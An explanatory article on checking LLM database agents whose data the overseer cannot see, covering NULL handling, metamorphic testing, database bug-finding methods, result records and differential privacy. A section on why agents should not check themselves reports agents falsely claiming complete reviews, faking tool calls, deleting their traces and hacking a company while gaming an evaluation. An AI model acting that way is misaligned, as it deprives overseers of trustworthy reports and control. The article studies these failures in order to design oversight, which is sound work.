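# Checking AI Agents That Act on Databases the Overseer Cannot See

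## Judging an agent's work without knowing the right answer

A database agent is a program built around a large language model. It takes a request in everyday language, turns it into database operations, and reports what it did or found. A manager might ask one for last month's refunds by region, or tell it to close every account that has been empty for a year. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) describes five roles for the agent: interpreting the request, planning the operations, putting the results into words, remembering material for later use, and taking actions such as writing data or sending messages.

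The model can reach the database only through the harness, the ordinary code that runs the queries the model writes, returns the results and can run further queries of its own. The overseer, the person or program responsible for judging the agent's work, often cannot inspect the data directly. Patient records and payrolls are private, some tables have billions of rows, and some databases sit behind an interface that gives only limited answers to specific questions.

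Silent errors, which are wrong results or changes that look plausible and raise no error message, are harder to notice than a crashed query. Zhang regards them as the dangerous failures in data work because the query runs, the numbers look ordinary, and somebody then acts on an unsupported conclusion.

Software testers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1970s, and database testers have worked on a version closer to ours since the 1990s. Much of what they learned also applies to agents, but understanding it requires a little SQL.

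### Tables, queries and NULL

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row describes one item, such as a customer, and each column holds one property, such as a name or a date. The schema describes which tables exist, what columns they have, what type of data each column takes and what constraints apply, but it doesn't include the data itself.

People and programs work with such a database through SQL (Structured Query Language). Its SELECT command fetches rows, and its UPDATE command changes values in existing rows. Either can include a predicate, the condition after the word WHERE that determines which rows the command applies to. A join combines rows from two tables when the pair meets a stated condition, for example to match customers with their orders.

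Consider an invented online shop whose customer table the overseer cannot read. The table has 10,000 rows, and a column named last_order gives the date of each customer's latest order. For 6,200 customers that date is 1 January 2025 or later. For 3,000 it is earlier. The other 800 opened an account and never bought anything, so for them the column is empty. Nobody has the status "lapsed" yet. A manager now asks the agent to mark as lapsed everyone who has not ordered since 1 January 2025, and the agent writes:

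```
UPDATE customers
SET status = 'lapsed'
WHERE last_order < '2025-01-01';
```

Most people would read that and approve it. It changes 3,000 rows, but the manager also meant the 800 people who never ordered, so the agent missed about a fifth of the 3,800 people it should have marked.

The cause is how SQL treats NULL, an empty value. According to *Comparison Functions and Operators*, in the manual for the widely used open-source database system PostgreSQL, an ordinary comparison with NULL gives a third truth value, unknown, instead of true or false. So 7 = NULL is unknown, and so is 7 <> NULL, which tests whether the two differ. For a customer who never ordered, last_order is NULL, so "last_order is earlier than 1 January 2025" is also unknown. According to the manual's *UPDATE* page, an UPDATE changes only the rows for which its condition is true.

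| Last order | Customers | Agent's predicate | Agent marks as lapsed | Manager wants marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 or later | 6,200 | false | no | no |
| Before 1 January 2025 | 3,000 | true | yes | yes |
| Never (NULL) | 800 | unknown | no | yes |

Turning the condition round does not help. The agent might have written NOT (last_order >= '2025-01-01'), which in English would cover everyone without a recent order. In PostgreSQL's *Logical Operators*, however, the truth table for NOT turns unknown into unknown, so this version also changes 3,000 rows. The predicate has to mention the empty values:

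```
WHERE last_order < '2025-01-01' OR last_order IS NULL
```

IS NULL is true for an empty value, and OR needs only one true side, so the 800 now qualify.

The database's response would not show the difference. After running the agent's version, PostgreSQL returns "UPDATE 3000", where 3000 is the number of rows updated. It would not report an error even if that number were zero.

Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues (2022) surveyed database users in *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users* and concluded that nulls are ubiquitous in practice and that SQL's features for handling them cause several different problems. Some queries also create NULLs. For example, an outer join in PostgreSQL can keep customers who have no matching order and fill their order columns with NULL.

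A different manager might have meant to exclude people who never bought anything, reasoning that they cannot lapse. The agent's answer of 3,000, from the same query on the same table, would then be correct.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. A formal specification or an earlier version of the program can serve as an oracle. Barr and colleagues class crash detection as an implicit oracle, since a crash is a fault in almost any program, but it misses silent errors. Where no automatic oracle is adequate, they write, the final source is a human who knows roughly what the system ought to do, but an overseer who cannot see the data lacks much of that knowledge.

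The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input. Sometimes the right answer takes too much work to find. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of the shortest route through a network. Anyone can check that each step of a proposed route follows a real link, but checking that no shorter route exists is a much bigger job when the network is large. In the shop's case, anyone with access could count the 800 empty dates in a moment, but the overseer has no access and so can't check the answer either.

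### Checking relations instead of answers

Chen, Cheung and Yiu, who worked at universities in Melbourne and Hong Kong, proposed a way of testing that needs no oracle in the usual sense. They named it metamorphic testing. The standard illustration came later and uses the sine function; Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, work it through. Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12), with the angle in radians. Few people could tell whether that is right. But the sine function has the property

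sin(x) = sin(π − x)

so a tester can run the program a second time on π − 12, which is about −8.858, and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding, the program has a fault. The tester finds this out without knowing the true value of either sine.

A rule of this sort is a metamorphic relation: it states how outputs must relate to one another when the inputs change in a known way. The original execution is the source run, and the altered one is the follow-up run. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey that Chen co-wrote, give the general form. Take a function f and two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ. A metamorphic relation R is a condition on those inputs together with their outputs,

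R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)),

which has to hold if the program is correct. For the sine, n is 2, x₂ is π − x₁, and the condition on the outputs is that they are equal.

The relation between the outputs need not be equality. Segura and colleagues trace the use of identities to earlier work on numerical programs and fault tolerance, and credit the 1998 report with extending the idea to relations of any type, including inequalities. One of their examples is a search engine, where adding a keyword should never increase the number of results. When they tried this on Google, "metamorphic" gave about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" gave 8,380, so the relation held. Similarly, in SQL, adding a condition with AND to a SELECT's predicate cannot increase the number of selected rows, so an increase means something is broken.

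Chen and colleagues were particularly interested in tests that a program had already passed, which testers usually did not look at again. In one example, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it. The program correctly returns position 6 for the value 25, but it has a bug that makes it skip one entry it should have kept each time it moves to the upper part of the list. Looking up the two neighbours of 25 reveals the bug, because the program should find 18 at position 5 and 40 at position 7, and it finds neither.

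They also considered live databases. If a program reports that a key does not exist in a huge production database, nobody will scan the whole database to confirm it. They suggest picking an existing entry at random and checking whether the program can find it. Follow-up tests in a production system, they add, must not modify the database. This restriction matters a good deal for agents, because a harness can usually repeat a SELECT without harm, but repeating an UPDATE such as "add 10 to every balance" would damage the data.

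Passing a metamorphic test proves much less than failing one. Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition, which a correct program must satisfy but a faulty one may satisfy too. For example, a program that returned 0 for every input would always pass the sine test. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts everything that is right, and sound if everything it accepts is right. By these definitions, a valid metamorphic relation is complete but generally not sound.

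Even a failed check is only as reliable as the relation it tests. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 relations for language tasks. A typical relation is that paraphrasing the input should leave the output the same. The average failure rate was 18%, but a manual review of 937 violations found that only around 62% were real faults. The rest were false alarms. A paraphrase can unintentionally change the meaning, and two different answers can both be acceptable.

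Rows and counts are easier to compare than sentences, so relations between SQL results should produce fewer false alarms than relations between sentences. A relation that starts by rewording the user's request will probably still have most of the difficulty of comparing natural language. Terragni lists relations for agents as an open research problem.

### How database testers met the same problem

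Testers of database systems, the software that stores the tables and runs the SQL, have their own version of the oracle problem. They can find crashes fairly easily by generating random queries in bulk until one brings the system down. *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (Rigger and Su, 2020) targets logic bugs, in which the system returns a wrong result without crashing, perhaps by leaving out a row. To recognise a logic bug, a tester has to know the right result, which nobody knows for a random query over random data. Working it out would take a second database system, which could have bugs too.

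In 1998, Slutz's tool RAGS ran the same query on several database systems and compared the results. It found many bugs. However, Rigger and Su explain that the method works only for queries that have the same meaning in all the systems. That common core of SQL is small, and systems differ in how they handle NULL, for example. Agreement between systems also proves little, since they may share a bug.

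One of the bugs that Rigger and Su found in SQLite, a small database system that most mobile phones contain, also involves NULL. They filled a column with a few numbers and a NULL, and asked for the rows whose value IS NOT 1. In SQLite that test treats NULL as different from 1, so the result should have included the row with the NULL, but SQLite left it out. It had used an index, a structure that speeds up searches, in a way that would be correct only if no NULL could pass the test. The bug had existed since 2013, and SQLite's developers classified it as critical. Rigger and Su caught it by choosing one row in advance and building a query that had to return it, so they needed to know the right answer for only that row.

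A random query has no purpose, so a tester who runs one only has to check whether the database handled it correctly. An overseer of agents must also check whether the query expresses what somebody wanted and whether the agent describes the result truthfully.

### Three places where the work can go wrong

The agent turns the manager's request into a query, runs the query to get a result, and reports that result to the manager. Any of these three steps can fail even if the other two go well.

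An intent error is a query that runs correctly but does not express what the user asked for. The agent's UPDATE is an intent error because its predicate left out 800 people whom the manager had in mind.

An execution error occurs when the database or interface carries out a correct query or call wrongly. Suppose the agent had remembered to add `OR last_order IS NULL`, but a fault like SQLite's made the database skip the rows with no date. The table would still end up with 3,000 lapsed customers, even though the query was correct.

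The last step fails when the agent misdescribes a correct result. It might mark all 3,800 customers but then report the count from an earlier attempt, so that the manager reads "3,000". Zhang gives a more realistic example, in which a user asks how many accounts were reachable from a certain account during March. The database returns its default page of 100 rows along with a total of 343. This supports the claim "343 accounts" but not "100 accounts", which is only the number of rows the agent received. If the agent then counts 12 rows on that page that meet some further condition, it can claim only that between 12 and 255 rows in the full result meet it, because any number of the 243 missing rows could too.

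In all three versions of the shop example, the manager reads that 3,000 customers are now lapsed, but each version needs a different repair. In two of them the table is wrong, and one needs a new query while the other needs a fix to the database software. In the third, only the message is wrong and needs correcting.

Zhang makes a finer division, listing nine obligations that an agent's answers and actions can carry. Three of them, intent fidelity, execution correctness and claim faithfulness, match these steps. Execution concerns facts that arise inside the data system, and a simple program can compare a claim with a recorded result. But intent connects a formal query to an informal wish, and Zhang holds that no mechanism inside the data system can establish it. The shop example supports this, because the table, the query and the count are identical for the manager who wanted the 800 and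 the one who did not.

An overseer can use three kinds of checks. Checks on relations between runs rerun a query in altered form and test whether the results are consistent. A partition check, for example, tests whether the rows where a predicate is true, false and unknown add up to the whole table. Differential execution runs two operations that should touch the same rows, or reach the same state, and compares the effects. Equivalence proof needs no data. It uses an equivalence prover, a program that tries to show that two queries give the same result on every possible database, or to find a database where they differ.

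A partition check on the agent's UPDATE would find 3,000 + 6,200 + 800 = 10,000 and pass. Differential execution would also pass, because a SELECT with the same predicate, run beforehand, would return the same 3,000 rows that the UPDATE changed. Both results would be correct, because the database executed the query as written. An attentive overseer might notice the 800 and ask who those people are. Otherwise, exposing the error requires a second interpretation of the request and a second query to compare with the first.

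## What the overseer may see and what must be recorded

The owner of a database decides how much of it an overseer may see, which determines the checks the overseer can use. A hospital might release only the layout of its tables, while a shop might let an auditor count rows without reading them. The table below lists five levels of access and what each would show about the agent's UPDATE on the shop's customers. An owner can grant several levels at once.

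| The overseer gets | Check | Result for the shop's UPDATE |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and query text | Equivalence proof | The agent's condition and the one with IS NULL differ when a date is empty |
| A pass or fail verdict | A check that the harness runs beside the data | Partition check: pass |
| Counts | Partition check | 3,000 + 6,200 + 800 = 10,000 |
| A resettable copy or branch | Differential execution | The UPDATE changes the same 3,000 rows that a matching SELECT returns |
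| Synthetic data | Trial runs on invented rows | An invented customer with no orders keeps the old status |

An equivalence prover needs the schema but not the rows. If the shop's schema forbade empty values in last_order, the two conditions would select the same customers in every possible table, and the agent's query would have no error.

With a pass or fail verdict, the overseer has to trust whoever ran the check. Zhang points to verifiable SQL as a way to reduce that trust. The owner commits to the database's contents in advance, and the server then supplies a cryptographic proof that a result is correct and complete for those contents. The overseer learns more from counts than from a verdict, because a "pass" would not show the 800.

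Differential execution requires the harness to run a write without touching the real table. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated version of a database that programs can change independently and that shares as much unchanged data as possible with the original. The harness can run the UPDATE on a branch, compare the effects and discard the branch. At the database company Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as human users, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025). The harness's branch holds the same private rows as the original, so it has to stay behind the same barrier, and the overseer receives only the outcome of the comparison.

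Resetting the database may not reset everything the agent touched. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes an agent that reads a schema into a Python session and tries alternative schemas. If the system branches only the database, the Python session keeps outdated information about the tables. If it branches only the session, the trial changes leak from one branch into another. If the shop's agent emails each customer it marks as lapsed, no rollback will recall those emails.

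The overseer can read every row only at the synthetic data level, because none of those rows are real. The value of synthetic data depends on whether it includes cases that expose errors. If every invented customer has an order date, for example, the agent's query and the correct one give identical results. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, mention earlier work that tests each query on several databases because a wrong query can return the right answer on one of them. Even good synthetic data cannot show how many real rows a query affects, or whether the real database carried it out correctly.

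### What to record with each result

A check made after the fact can use only what was recorded. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies an AI research assistant that searches a historical archive for the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The archive held 4,772 documents for the year 1920, but the assistant's date search fetched at most 20, and the text it passed to the agent began "Found 20 document(s)".

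Jeffries wrote 30 false answers, such as a statement that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from 1920, and asked three language models whether the tool's output supported each one. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments. When the output included the missing information, such as a note that it was showing the first 20 of 4,772 matches, they rejected the answers in all 90. The results show that a verifier can be useless when the tool leaves out the deciding fact. They do not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Jeffries built the cases around known defects and some of the clearer outputs also included instructions to the model.

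Zhang's remedy is to attach a descriptor to each result, recording the conditions under which it holds. For the earlier question about accounts reachable during March, the system would need to record at least the following.

| Record | Value in the example | Use in a later check |
|---|---|---|
| Query text | Accounts reachable from account *a*, 1–31 March | Shows which question the database answered |
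| Snapshot version | The database as recorded on 1 March | Shows which data the answer describes |
| Rows delivered | 100 | Shows what the agent could have read |
| Exact total | 343 | Settles claims about the number of accounts |
| Truncation | Cut at the default page size | Warns that the agent saw only part of the result |

To test a claim against this record, Zhang considers every complete result that would fit it. If R is the set of 100 delivered rows, the possible results are

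{ S : R ⊆ S and |S| = 343 }

which means every set of 343 rows that includes those 100. A claim is certified if it is true of all of them. "343 accounts" passes, and the record refutes "100 accounts" because no possible result has 100 rows. For the 12 rows on the page that met a further condition, the record certifies only the interval from 12 to 255, because every count in that range occurs in some possible result.

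The overseer cannot settle other claims from the page alone. Even if no account on the page is in Ohio, there may still be one among the missing rows. The highest balance on the page is a lower bound for the highest balance overall. Without the recorded total, the agent could claim only "at least 100 accounts". These checks cover the contents of the database, and Zhang says explicitly that they cannot certify claims about the world.

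The snapshot version matters because a saved answer can be reused after the data has changed. In Zhang's example, somebody corrects an error in the data on 10 March, and a fraud report later reuses the saved answer, 343. From the record, a checker can see that 343 described the database as it stood on 1 March and mark the answer as possibly out of date.

"Rows delivered" has to mean rows that reached the model, because the harness may shorten a result after the database returns it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) found that one harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results over 720 runs, about a third, and that every cut left the data malformed. Among the cut results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls and another in 4.7%. The database's log would have shown both fields as delivered.

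### Why not run the query again later?

An overseer could skip all this record-keeping and repeat the query whenever a claim looks doubtful. Zhang gives four reasons why that often fails:

- The data may sit behind an interface or tool that cannot replay a request.
- The state that the agent read may no longer exist, because nobody kept a snapshot.
- Some operations give varying results. A system might ask a language model to judge whether each customer complaint is "serious", for instance, and get a different answer the next day.
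- Running an expensive query twice doubles its cost.

Running the agent again is no better, because its output can change. In one test Zhang cites, 1,000 runs of a single prompt produced 80 different completions, even with the model's deliberate randomness turned off. Zhang therefore prefers to certify at run time, when the facts are available, and keeps re-execution as a fallback. But producing the evidence can take as much work as the query itself. For example, a total is easy to record, but finding it may require the database to scan far beyond the page the agent wanted.

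### Does the agent's report match what it ran?

If the query and its result are recorded, a program can compare them with what the agent told the user. Dutta and Moharir tried this on 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a benchmark of plain-language questions about realistic databases. They used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with three styles of prompt. The model wrote SQL directly under the first, and under the second it began with a short summary of the operations it intended. Under the third, it first filled in a structured "execution contract" listing the tables, joins, filters and calculations.

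| Prompt | Query ran | Report matched computation | Answer correct | Correct answers that failed the trace check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct SQL | 84% | 84% | 20% | 11 of 20 |
| Summary, then SQL | 83% | 67% | 22% | 13 of 22 |
| Contract, then SQL | 82% | 82% | 24% | 11 of 24 |

The "report matched computation" column is the one an overseer could reproduce without knowing the right answer. To pass, the final answer had to follow from the query that ran, and any summary or contract had to agree with that query. With summaries, at least 16 of the 100 queries ran without an error but still failed this test, partly because some summaries misdescribed what the SQL did. The plain-English summary is the part an overseer would most like to read, but it was also the least dependable, so an overseer who can read SQL should read the query itself.

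The last two columns needed a reference query for each question, which an overseer would not normally have. In roughly half the correct answers, the checker judged that the computation differed from the reference in some important way, such as a missing filter or a wrong join. A query with such an error may give a wrong answer once the data change. But some of the rejected queries were valid rewrites that the checker could not match to the reference. The samples are also small: for direct SQL, the 95% interval around 55% runs from 31.5% to 76.9%, and the three intervals overlap too much to rank the prompts. The low accuracy is partly due to a deliberately simple set-up and is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

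### Why the agent should not check itself

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to ask the agent to run the partition check and report the outcome, even though that would be simpler. In the study, twelve models reviewed sets of files, in tasks such as a security audit, and the record of tool calls showed which files each agent had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, its final response either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

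Smyth and colleagues designed these file reviews to demand thorough reading, so the rates may not carry over to database work. But a false "I ran the check and it passed" would be the same kind of statement, and an overseer who cannot see the data could not spot it.

The harness should therefore run the check and write the record. Zhang wants audit records to be append-only, so that nobody can alter old entries, and stored where the agent cannot write, because people can induce agents to delete their own traces. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. METR, which tests AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

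Having another language model do the checking helps less than one might hope. Zhang notes that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, and Jeffries found that verifiers needed the right question as well as the right facts. In a separate test on false answers that agents had written, verifiers given the missing facts still accepted 56 of 92 when asked only whether the answer was "supported", but none when asked whether it was correct. A few lines of ordinary code can add up three counts instead. The harness also has to act on the outcome, for example by blocking a result, because the agent can ignore a warning.

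### How a check can leak data

Comparing two counts can reveal information about one person. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer who sees only how many employees are receiving cancer treatment. If the number rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer learns something about that employee's health.

The same thing can happen in the shop. If one count finds 3,000 customers with an old order date, and another, with `AND customer_id <> 5107` added, finds 2,999, then customer 5107 has evidently not ordered since 1 January 2025. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a paper on language-model interfaces to databases, lists this kind of subtraction as an attack. In another of its examples, a list of the students who are not disabled reveals which students are. A partition check queries complements of this kind every time it runs.

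Differential privacy limits the leak by adding random noise to each answer. *Privacy Integrated Queries* (McSherry, 2010) describes a system that gives analysts noisy totals and never shows them a row. Each query has a privacy parameter, ε. Adding or removing any one row can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives better protection. For a count, the system adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, which is a random number equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of √2/ε.

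Take a partition check with noise of scale 1 on each of its four counts. The harness calculates

total − (true + false + unknown)

which would be exactly 0 without noise. Each count has a noise variance of 2, so the variance of the whole expression is 8 and its standard deviation is √8, or about 2.8. If a fault made the database drop the 800 customers with no order date from the unknown part, the result would be around 800, far outside anything the noise could produce. One missing customer would shift it by 1, which nobody could distinguish from noise.

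Suppose the harness raises an alarm when the result is more than 8 away from zero. Noise alone would then trigger a false alarm in about 1.0% of checks. One missing row would raise the chance of an alarm to only 1.2%, but 20 missing rows would trigger an alarm almost every time. NIST, the US standards institute, advises users of differential privacy to make sure the signal is significantly larger than the noise, and treats a useless answer about a single individual as intended.

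Under McSherry's rules for combining queries, the four counts, each with a privacy loss of 1, have a total loss of 2. Losses normally add up, but when queries cover separate parts of the data, only the largest loss counts, because each row can affect only one of the queries. The true, false and unknown parts don't overlap, so their counts have a combined loss of 1. The count of the whole table adds another 1.

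A cost of 2 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is fairly weak protection. Doubling the noise brings the cost down to 1 and raises the standard deviation to about 5.7, and the 800 would still stand out. Two things can push the cost up:

- One person may have many rows. In a table of orders, a customer with 12 orders could lose 12 times as much privacy as someone with one.
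- A faulty database might count the same row in two parts. The parts would then overlap, and the calculation that gave a cost of 2 would no longer hold.

Repeated checks also add to the privacy loss, since anyone who could ask for the same count a hundred times could average the noise away. McSherry's system gives each analyst a fixed allowance and refuses any query that would exceed it. With an allowance of 10, an overseer could run five of these partition checks.

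The owner can avoid the noise by having the harness add up the exact counts where the data is stored and release only a verdict. If the database works correctly, a partition check passes whatever the rows contain, so a pass reveals nothing about any customer. This version would also catch a single missing row, although the overseer would no longer see the 800. Other verdicts are less safe. If the harness tests an agent's claim that no customer met a condition, and the condition describes one particular person, either verdict reveals whether that person met it.

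## Checking that a query was carried out as written

A harness that can run its own queries where the data is stored can check for execution errors in the database or interface. Database testers look for such errors by running a query in two forms whose results must agree. Their tools try thousands of random queries on small invented tables, while an overseer has a single query from an agent and a real table, but the results must agree in either case.

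The harness should do both runs on the same snapshot of the data. Otherwise, if five customers sign up between one count and the next, the counts can disagree even though nothing is wrong.

### A row that must come back

Pivoted Query Synthesis, the method that exposed SQLite's bug with NULL, starts by filling a few tables with random values and picking one row, the pivot row. The tool then writes a random condition and works out its value for that row with a small interpreter of its own. What it does next depends on the value:

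- If the condition is true, the tool keeps it.
- If it is false, the tool puts NOT in front.
- If it is unknown, the tool adds IS NULL at the end.

The resulting condition is always true for the pivot row, so a SELECT that uses it must return that row. Suppose the pivot row is a shop customer who never ordered. The agent's condition, `last_order < '2025-01-01'`, evaluates to NULL for this customer, so the tool would change it to `(last_order < '2025-01-01') IS NULL`. If the database then left the customer out, it would have a bug.

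An overseer can also use a known row without adjusting the condition. If the overseer knows of one customer who never ordered, and knows the manager wants such customers marked, a SELECT with the agent's original condition should return that customer. It doesn't, so this one row is enough to reveal the intent error. A testing tool could not do this because it has no information about what the manager wants.

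In the published version of their paper, Rigger and Su report 121 bugs in SQLite, MySQL and PostgreSQL, of which developers fixed or verified 96. In the preprint, where the totals differ slightly, they report 99 true bugs, of which they found 61 through a missing pivot row and most of the others through unexpected error messages.

The interpreter takes the most work to write because it has to reproduce every operator that the conditions use. The text-matching operator LIKE alone took more than 50 lines of code. The check also covers only the pivot row, so the database could return that row twice, or omit another row that belongs in the result, and still pass.

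### Moving the condition out of WHERE

Databases avoid reading every row when they can. For example, an index on last_order lets a database go straight to the early dates. The query optimizer, which plans how to run each query, chooses such shortcuts, and a faulty one can make the query miss rows.

Rigger and Su (2020), in *Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction*, compare a query with a version that leaves the optimizer almost nothing to do. The method is known as NoREC. For the shop, the two versions would be:

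```
SELECT * FROM customers
WHERE last_order < '2025-01-01';

SELECT (last_order < '2025-01-01') IS TRUE
FROM customers;
```

The first query returns the customers who meet the condition. The second has no WHERE, so the database must go through all 10,000 customers and return true or false for each. A condition should have the same value for a given row wherever it appears in a query, so the number of rows from the first query must equal the number of "true" values from the second. In the shop both numbers are 3,000. The other 7,000 values are "false", including 800 unknowns that IS TRUE turns into false.

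One SQLite bug appeared when a query searched a table containing only the number −1 for values beginning with a minus sign. With the condition in the WHERE clause, SQLite used an index and returned nothing. It correctly returned "true" when the condition was moved out of that clause.

Rigger and Su found 159 new bugs in four database systems this way, and developers fixed 141 of them. Only 51 were optimization bugs, the kind the comparison targets, and none of those were in PostgreSQL. The other bugs were crashes and unexpected errors.

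Comparing counts suits an overseer who cannot see rows. It would miss an error in which a wrong row replaced a right one, but such errors seem to be rare. When Rigger and Su also compared the rows' contents, they found only one more bug. A bigger drawback for real databases is that the second query has to read the whole table, which takes a long time if the table has billions of rows.

### Adding up true, false and unknown

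*Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (Rigger and Su, 2020) introduced the partition check as Ternary Logic Partitioning (TLP). It splits a query into three queries, using a condition p, its negation, and a test for whether p is unknown.

| Value of p for a row | p | NOT p | p IS NULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | true | false | false |
| False | false | true | false |
| Unknown | unknown | unknown | true |

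Each line of the table contains "true" in exactly one of the last three columns. Since a query returns a row only when its condition is true, every row belongs to exactly one of the three results. If N stands for the number of rows, then

N(all) = N(p) + N(NOT p) + N(p IS NULL)

For the agent's condition, the check is 10,000 = 3,000 + 6,200 + 800. It passes despite the agent's mistake because the three counts add up to the total whatever the condition is, even if it tests the length of the customer's surname.

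Someone who forgot about NULL might add only the first two parts and get 3,000 + 6,200 = 9,200. In a test of the database, the missing 800 would be a false alarm. But here the overseer learns that the agent's condition is neither true nor false for 800 customers, and in this query the only possible reason is that they have no order date. The overseer can ask the manager what should happen to them.

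A shorter query, which counts customers with `last_order = last_order`, would also return 9,200. *No More Nulls!* (2023) points out that the condition x = x drops the rows where x is empty, even though it looks as if it must always be true.

The check also works for some calculations over many rows. The highest value in a table must equal the highest of the three parts' maxima. An average needs more care, as the slides for *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* show. Suppose the 3,000 customers with old orders have 10 loyalty points each, the 6,200 recent ones have 5 and the 800 without orders have 1. The average of the three averages is 5.33, but the average customer has

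(3,000 × 10 + 6,200 × 5 + 800 × 1) / 10,000 = 6.18 points

To avoid a false alarm, the harness has to fetch a sum and a count from each part and divide only at the end.

Rigger and Su found 175 bugs with their partitioning tool, including 77 logic bugs, and developers fixed 125 of the 175. A report in MySQL's bug tracker describes a query with several nested joins that returned a count of 25, while the counts from its three parts added up to 2,525.

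Zhang and Rigger (2025) point out in *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* that TLP does not detect the fault when a database always evaluates a condition the wrong way round. In the shop, the parts would still add up to 10,000 (6,200 + 3,000 + 800), but the agent's UPDATE would mark the 6,200 active customers as lapsed. NoREC would also miss the fault if the database reversed the condition in both of its queries. Pivoted Query Synthesis could catch it, because its interpreter evaluates the condition independently of the database.

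### Filters with several conditions

Wrong results are rare in mature database systems, and testers often need thousands of queries to find one. Agents also work through web interfaces (APIs) that have been tested much less. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested 15 public research APIs and found that 11 silently accepted at least one plausible mistake, for example by ignoring a filter with a misspelled name.

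A count identity can expose this. Take a filter F that consists of some conditions C followed by a last condition q. Among the rows that satisfy C, q can be true, false or unknown, so the partition check gives

N(C) = N(C AND q) + N(C AND NOT q) + N(C AND (q IS NULL))

If q is never unknown for these rows, the last term is zero. What remains is

N(F) + N(F with its last condition negated) = N(F without its last condition)

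Suppose the agent asks the shop's API for customers in Poland whose last order was before 1 January 2025. The shop has 1,000 Polish customers. The API's date filter is named `last_order_before`, but the agent writes `last_ordered_before`, and the API ignores the unrecognised name. The table compares this mistake with three other situations.

| Situation | N(F) | Last condition negated | Sum | Without last condition |
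|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter works, every customer has a date | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| API ignores the date filter | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Filter works, 80 customers have no date | 300 | 620 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Agent counts rows on a page that stops at 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The simple identity assumes that no values are missing, unlike in the third situation. Missing values can only make the sum too small, so a sum that is too large means something has gone wrong. If the sum is too small, the overseer needs the count of unknowns to tell a fault from missing values.

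Checking only the last condition can miss a failure in another. If the API ignored the country instead, all three counts would cover the whole shop. Two of them, 3,000 and 6,200, would add up to 9,200, which is 800 short of the third, 10,000. That shortfall would look like ordinary missing dates, even though the agent had asked only about Poland. The harness should therefore repeat the check with each condition in last place. This takes 2k + 1 counts for k conditions, because the harness can reuse N(F). The Polish query, with two conditions, needs five.

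Many APIs have no NOT operator. For dates and numbers, the harness can query the opposite range instead, here "on or after 1 January 2025". The identity still holds if the API misinterprets a condition the same way in both queries. For example, it might interpret 01/02/2025 as 2 January when the agent meant 1 February. Both halves would then use the same wrong boundary and still add up.

### Subqueries, joins and intermediate results

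Real questions often need more than a simple filter, such as a subquery, which is a query inside another query. None of the three older methods handles subqueries well. Zhang and Rigger's method, CODDTest, is based on constant folding, a compiler technique that replaces a calculation such as 1 + 2 + 3 with its result, 6.

In one example, a table lists two pupils in class 1, with scores of 90 and 80, and one in class 2, with a score of 83. The query selects pupils who scored above their own class's average, using a subquery to calculate the average for each pupil's class. The tester first runs the subquery separately, getting 85 for class 1 and 83 for class 2, and then replaces the subquery in the main query with those numbers. Both versions of the query must return only the pupil who scored 90.

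Zhang and Rigger used this method to find 45 bugs in five well-tested systems, including 24 logic bugs. By their own analysis, the other leading methods could not have found 11 of the logic bugs.

Jiang and Su, in *Detecting Logic Bugs in Database Engines via Equivalent Expression Transformation*, change small parts of a query instead of the whole. Their method, EET, relies on the fact that for any condition r,

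r OR (NOT r) OR (r IS NULL)

is always true, for the same reason that the partition check works. Joining something true to a condition p with AND leaves p as it was, even if p is unknown. The tester can therefore replace p anywhere in a query with

(r OR (NOT r) OR (r IS NULL)) AND p

and expect the same result. The new version is clumsier, so the database may run it differently. Jiang and Su found 66 bugs, 35 of them logic bugs, and one had been in PostgreSQL for 20 years.

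For joins, Lyu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations*, use the idea that an inner join, which keeps only matching rows, resembles the overlap of two sets. Take a first table with the values 1, 2, 3 and a second with 1, 3, 4, and look at the first table's column after each kind of join:

| Join | Values from the first table |
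|---|---|
| Inner join: matches only | 1, 3 |
| Left outer join: also keeps unmatched rows from the first table | 1, 2, 3 |
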